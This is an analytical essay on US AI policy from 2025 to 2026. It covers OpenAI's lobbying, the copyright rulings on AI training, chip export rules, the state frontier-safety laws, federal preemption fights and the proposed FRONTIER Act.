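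On 1 September 2026, the government weighed in on litigation as OpenAI had requested. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the US Department of Justice backed the company against The New York Times, which had sued it in 2023 over the use of millions of articles. The department called training highly transformative and warned that only the largest companies might be able to afford licenses. It also dismissed Judge Chhabria's reasoning about market harm as "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

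The lawyers repeated Lehane's national-security argument in a weaker form. In a footnote, they took no position on whether licensing would be feasible, but wrote that "whether or not" licensing posed an existential threat to the American industry, it would put companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. That is much easier to defend than the claim that the race would be over. *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that the filing does not bind the judge.

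Four weeks later, rights holders won the first appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. The Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross Intelligence, which had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to train its search engine. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She noted that Ross's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions and was not generative.

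The two sides disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written on behalf of rights holders, presented it as a warning to companies like OpenAI, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticized it as a disservice to fair use. The ruling doesn't bind the New York court hearing OpenAI's case, and a general-purpose chatbot is a less direct substitute for a newspaper than one legal search engine is for another. But the Times argues that OpenAI's products replace its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

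That case was still awaiting a ruling in early November 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were suing over 10.8 million works. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered the judge a compromise that treated training as probably fair use, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the law was still unsettled on 5 November. Twenty months after Lehane's warning, American companies were still ahead, even though they had no guarantee of fair use.

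### Who could buy American chips

Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, but change which countries belonged in each.

| | January 2025 rule | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | The United States and 18 close allies, with few restrictions | Any country that commits to "democratic AI principles" and presents a fairly low risk of passing chips on |
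| Tier II | Most of the world, with a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, plus exceptions | Only countries with a history of letting chips or other American technology reach Tier III, and no country caps |
| Tier III | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, with a near-total ban | Much the same countries, possibly with controls on more types of chips and on components |

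Lehane used an idea from sales, the total market, which he defined as the whole world except China and its few allies. He argued that the United States should win as much of it as possible before Chinese suppliers did. A country that can't buy enough American chips may well turn to Huawei. But each additional country with unlimited access gives smugglers another route to China. The proposed test for Tier I was also vague. A government would qualify by using AI in ways that "promote more freedoms" for its citizens, and Lehane did not say how officials would judge that.

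The proposed ban on Chinese technology drew the most attention. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of it "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek", and one commentator he quoted called the idea "disgraceful". Lehane made two separate proposals. The first was for the United States to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei chips. The second was that security requirements for data centers in Tier I countries could include a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models that "violate user privacy and create security risks", for example by making it easier to steal intellectual property.

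The ban on models therefore applied to data centers. It would not have stopped someone from running DeepSeek on a laptop, but it could have reached much further than a rule for government buildings, because businesses rent most of their AI from data centers. Microsoft was already offering R1 to its cloud customers. The wording leaves unclear whether every Chinese model would count as a security risk or only those that failed some test. Mowshowitz thought the better response was to offer customers a superior product. He wrote that when the head of Saudi Aramco praised DeepSeek, American companies should have asked whether the executive had tried Claude or ChatGPT.

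The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that the rule was too complex and offended Tier II countries. The withdrawal removed the country caps, as OpenAI wanted, but also the tiers it had wanted to keep. Officials negotiated with individual governments instead. Nine days after the withdrawal, OpenAI announced a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates, which had been a Tier II country under the rule. In July, President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems, which was close to what Lehane wanted.

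Lehane had suggested extending export controls on China to chips for large-scale inference (running trained models), but policy moved the other way. In April 2025 the government did restrict the H20, a chip well suited to inference that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for reviewing such sales case by case. If the race is as close as Lehane claimed, these decisions matter more than copyright, since Liang said DeepSeek lacked chips.

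### The objection to racing

Some critics rejected the framing altogether. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "full jingoism in the first paragraph". He granted that American regulation could help China, perhaps critically if the United States copied Europe, but noted that every industry would like to say that any requirement helps its competitors. The argument applies equally to a costly, useless rule and to one that prevents a disaster at small expense.

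For people worried about AI safety, the bigger problem is that a race makes both sides more willing to take risks. A developer that expects a rival to release a dangerous model next month has less reason to spend that month testing its own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI itself worried about AI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did.

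Eight days before Lehane sent the letter, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published a paper arguing that an American push for dominance through superintelligence could provoke China into sabotage or worse. They still wanted to keep advanced chips out of hostile hands. One can therefore support the export controls Lehane proposed for China without accepting that the United States should hurry.

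John Pressman argued in OpenAI's defense that it was answering the question the White House had asked, which is partly persuasive here too. But the White House also asked about risks and safety standards, and Anthropic raised them in its response.

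## What has become of the request for preemption?

As of early December 2026, Congress had considered several times whether to override state AI laws but had not done so. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models. OpenAI had come to support those laws, but it still wanted Congress to replace them with a national standard.

### The moratorium and the AI Action Plan

The first attempt in Congress went much further than OpenAI's request. In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including laws on political deepfakes and hiring software as well as frontier safety. Companies would not have had to let anyone test their models in return. Several companies and lobbying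 groups had asked for some form of preemption that spring, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's letter led to the moratorium.

The House passed the package by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

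Three weeks later the administration published the AI Action Plan, which did not propose preemption. The plan said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights "to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and that the Federal Communications Commission look into whether state rules obstructed its work. It also assigned CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. This resembles the testing half of Lehane's proposal but does not include the relief from state laws.

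### Executive Order 14365 and the footnote

The White House next tried to put the ban into a defense bill, according to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay by a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts. When that failed too, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. In it he told:

- the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws
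- the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them
- the federal communications and trade commissions to consider whether their own powers could displace state rules
- his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress

Three days before the signing, the National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents would quote footnote 5 of the letter, in which Lehane had acknowledged that preemption requires an act of Congress. They would use it to argue that even a company that stood to gain from the order understood that a president could not override state laws alone.

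That would have been a good point against an order that declared state laws void, but Trump's more careful order left every state law in force until a judge, an agency with the necessary authority or Congress decided otherwise. The footnote was embarrassing, but a company's opinion on constitutional law also carries little weight in court.

The order's main weakness was that the task force needed a legal theory. One option was to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California pork law, even though most of the farmers who had to change their practices were in other states. The threat to withhold money was more immediate, particularly for rural states with large broadband grants, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the growth of state regulation. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried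 to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI.

In its legislative proposal of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating model development, which it described as an interstate matter with consequences for national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power to protect children. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Companies would have escaped state laws on frontier models without facing a new federal regulator, close to what critics had accused OpenAI of seeking a year earlier.

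### OpenAI and the state laws

During the federal debate over preemption, Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with a milder bill, SB 53. It required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and it capped fines at $1 million per violation.

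In August 2025, while the bill was pending, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom about "harmonizing" state rules with federal and international ones. He suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had joined the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had signed such an agreement with the AI Safety Institute a year earlier, so it would already have met the condition. California would have had to rely on an agreement it couldn't enforce. The proposal was a state-level version of the trade in the March letter and did not need Congress.

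Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but it welcomed the law afterwards as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which she had revised to follow California's law closely. OpenAI expressed support for that law too. Illinois followed with SB 315, the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

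By May 2026 OpenAI called this pattern reverse federalism, in which large states pass matching safety laws and Congress then turns them into a national standard. Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states could create "a de facto national standard" even if Congress did nothing. A developer could satisfy California, New York and Illinois together by publishing one framework, reporting its incidents and hiring one auditor, and it would have little more to do if the next ten states copied those requirements.

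OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, sets out what the company thinks Congress should do. The table compares it with the March 2025 letter.

| | Letter, March 2025 | Blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before public release for the most capable models, once CAISI has the staff and expertise |
| What companies must do | Nothing, unless they join the partnership | Assess and reduce severe risks, publish a safety framework, undergo yearly outside audits, report incidents, secure model weights, protect whistleblowers |
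| Can the government block a release? | No | No, but companies must publish CAISI's findings and their response |
| State laws that fall | Those on frontier model security, such as SB 1047 | Those on the same frontier safety risks as the federal law, which would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| What replaces them | A voluntary partnership | A federal law based on the three state laws, with enforceable penalties |

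Companies would owe the public much more under the blueprint than under OpenAI's March 2025 proposal. The earlier letter offered cooperation in exchange for relief. The blueprint calls for legal duties with consequences for breaking them, and says liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors". The letter concentrated on competition with China, whereas the blueprint covers loss of control, misalignment and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. It describes recursive self-improvement as potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade".

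OpenAI still left release decisions to the developer. Suppose CAISI's testers found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and they recommended a fix. Under the blueprint, the developer could decline to make the fix, publish the finding with an explanation, and release the model anyway. Publicity would deter some companies, and lawsuits might follow a release. But the blueprint also says that decisions about frontier risks should not be left to "private companies acting alone", which is hard to reconcile with letting the developer make this one.

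The testing requirement has another gap. If CAISI misses its deadline because it lacks staff or computers, the developer may release the model without penalty. A deadline makes sense because an overloaded agency could otherwise hold up every new model for months. But Congress could then weaken the requirement by underfunding the agency, while the state laws stayed preempted.

### Two readings of the shift

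Lehane presents the new position as a practical route to a national standard. He argues that states moved first because Congress was stuck, that their agreement made a federal law easier to write, and that a common American framework would be the basis for an international one. On this reading, OpenAI wants what Jason Kwon said it wanted in 2024, serious federal rules for a national problem, and has found a better way to get them.

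OpenAI's actions in 2026 give this some support. In August it asked California to strengthen its frontier safety law, and in September it backed more bills there. OpenAI would have had little reason to do either if it only wanted to keep rules weak.

The less charitable reading is that OpenAI accepted the state laws it could not prevent and now wants to stop stricter ones. Lehane listed three elements that states should have in common: safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that going further would risk "policy creep", and said states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national-security risks. OpenAI has also warned about a bill in Massachusetts. Matching state laws can set a maximum as well as a minimum, because any state that adds a requirement would then be creating the patchwork.

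Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, is among those who doubt OpenAI's account, and he has personal reasons to distrust the company. In October 2025 he reported that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private communications with California legislators and others. Encode had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding the group, which had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Calvin said Musk was not a funder.

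Critics also point to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2025, he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Its other main backer is Andreessen Horowitz. The group campaigns for a single national AI policy and against what it considers a patchwork of state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The money was Brockman's own, so it doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's policy. But legislators considering going beyond the three state laws would have noticed that OpenAI was praising those laws while its president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of one of them.

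Both readings fit most of the facts because they attribute the same goal to OpenAI, which wanted states out of frontier safety in both 2025 and 2026. OpenAI did change what it would concede in return, in good part because of what the states did. Trahan points out that if Congress had adopted the moratorium in July 2025, Illinois would not have its audit law, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act would never have taken effect. OpenAI would then have had no state consensus to propose as the basis for a federal law.

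### The federal bills of 2026

Two days after OpenAI published the blueprint, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal duties for frontier developers borrowed heavily from the three state laws, DLA Piper found, and two of the main sections would also have expired after three years.

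The draft would have displaced more than frontier safety laws. A fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would have developed voluntary standards to replace the watermarking rule. Without the training data law, a musician who wanted to know whether a startup had trained on her songs would have lost a right to information.

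Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. The group wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The sponsors moved in that direction in July, when they introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill's duties grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits.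 Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need a licensed outside organization to assess continually whether they are keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That organization would have access to their unredacted records at any time.

Unlike the blueprint, the bill would let the government stop a model. If the outside assessors thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full one. A company that ignored the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. In the virus example, the Secretary could suspend the model even if the developer refused to fix it.

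The preemption clause is also narrower. It bars states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. California's training-data law would apparently survive, and SB 53's whistleblower protections might too, since the clause doesn't mention them. State attorneys general could enforce the main federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company broke its promises for a month, the maximum penalty would be far more than California can now collect.

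The narrower clause won over some skeptics. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, agreed that the bill was an improvement but still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

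Senate negotiators were working on their own version. Their September draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the autumn, members of both chambers had proposed the national standard that OpenAI wanted, along with a government power over model releases that it had argued against.

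### After the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, which has strengthened supporters of strict rules. Trahan is updating the FRONTIER Act to tighten the federal rules. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest labs, and developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, if a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough.

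The new majority could also reopen the preemption clause, which in the July bill stops states from adding to the federal rules in the areas it covers. Floor preemption would instead set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. If the federal law required one audit a year, California could require two. A floor would give OpenAI much less than it asked for, because the company would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

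H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it, though they should find willing colleagues. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised to advance bills on mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He was responding to a letter from John Hickenlooper of Colorado that called for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

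The obstacle is President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto.

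Preemption can now serve as a bargaining chip. The White House has wanted it since 2025 but needs Congress to pass it, and Democrats can't easily get the binding rules they want without the president's signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to favor light-touch rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, told Reuters that the chances of legislation were "much higher than people anticipate", because an AI crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He said Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress has to pass every year. The White House had tried to pass its ban on state laws the same way.
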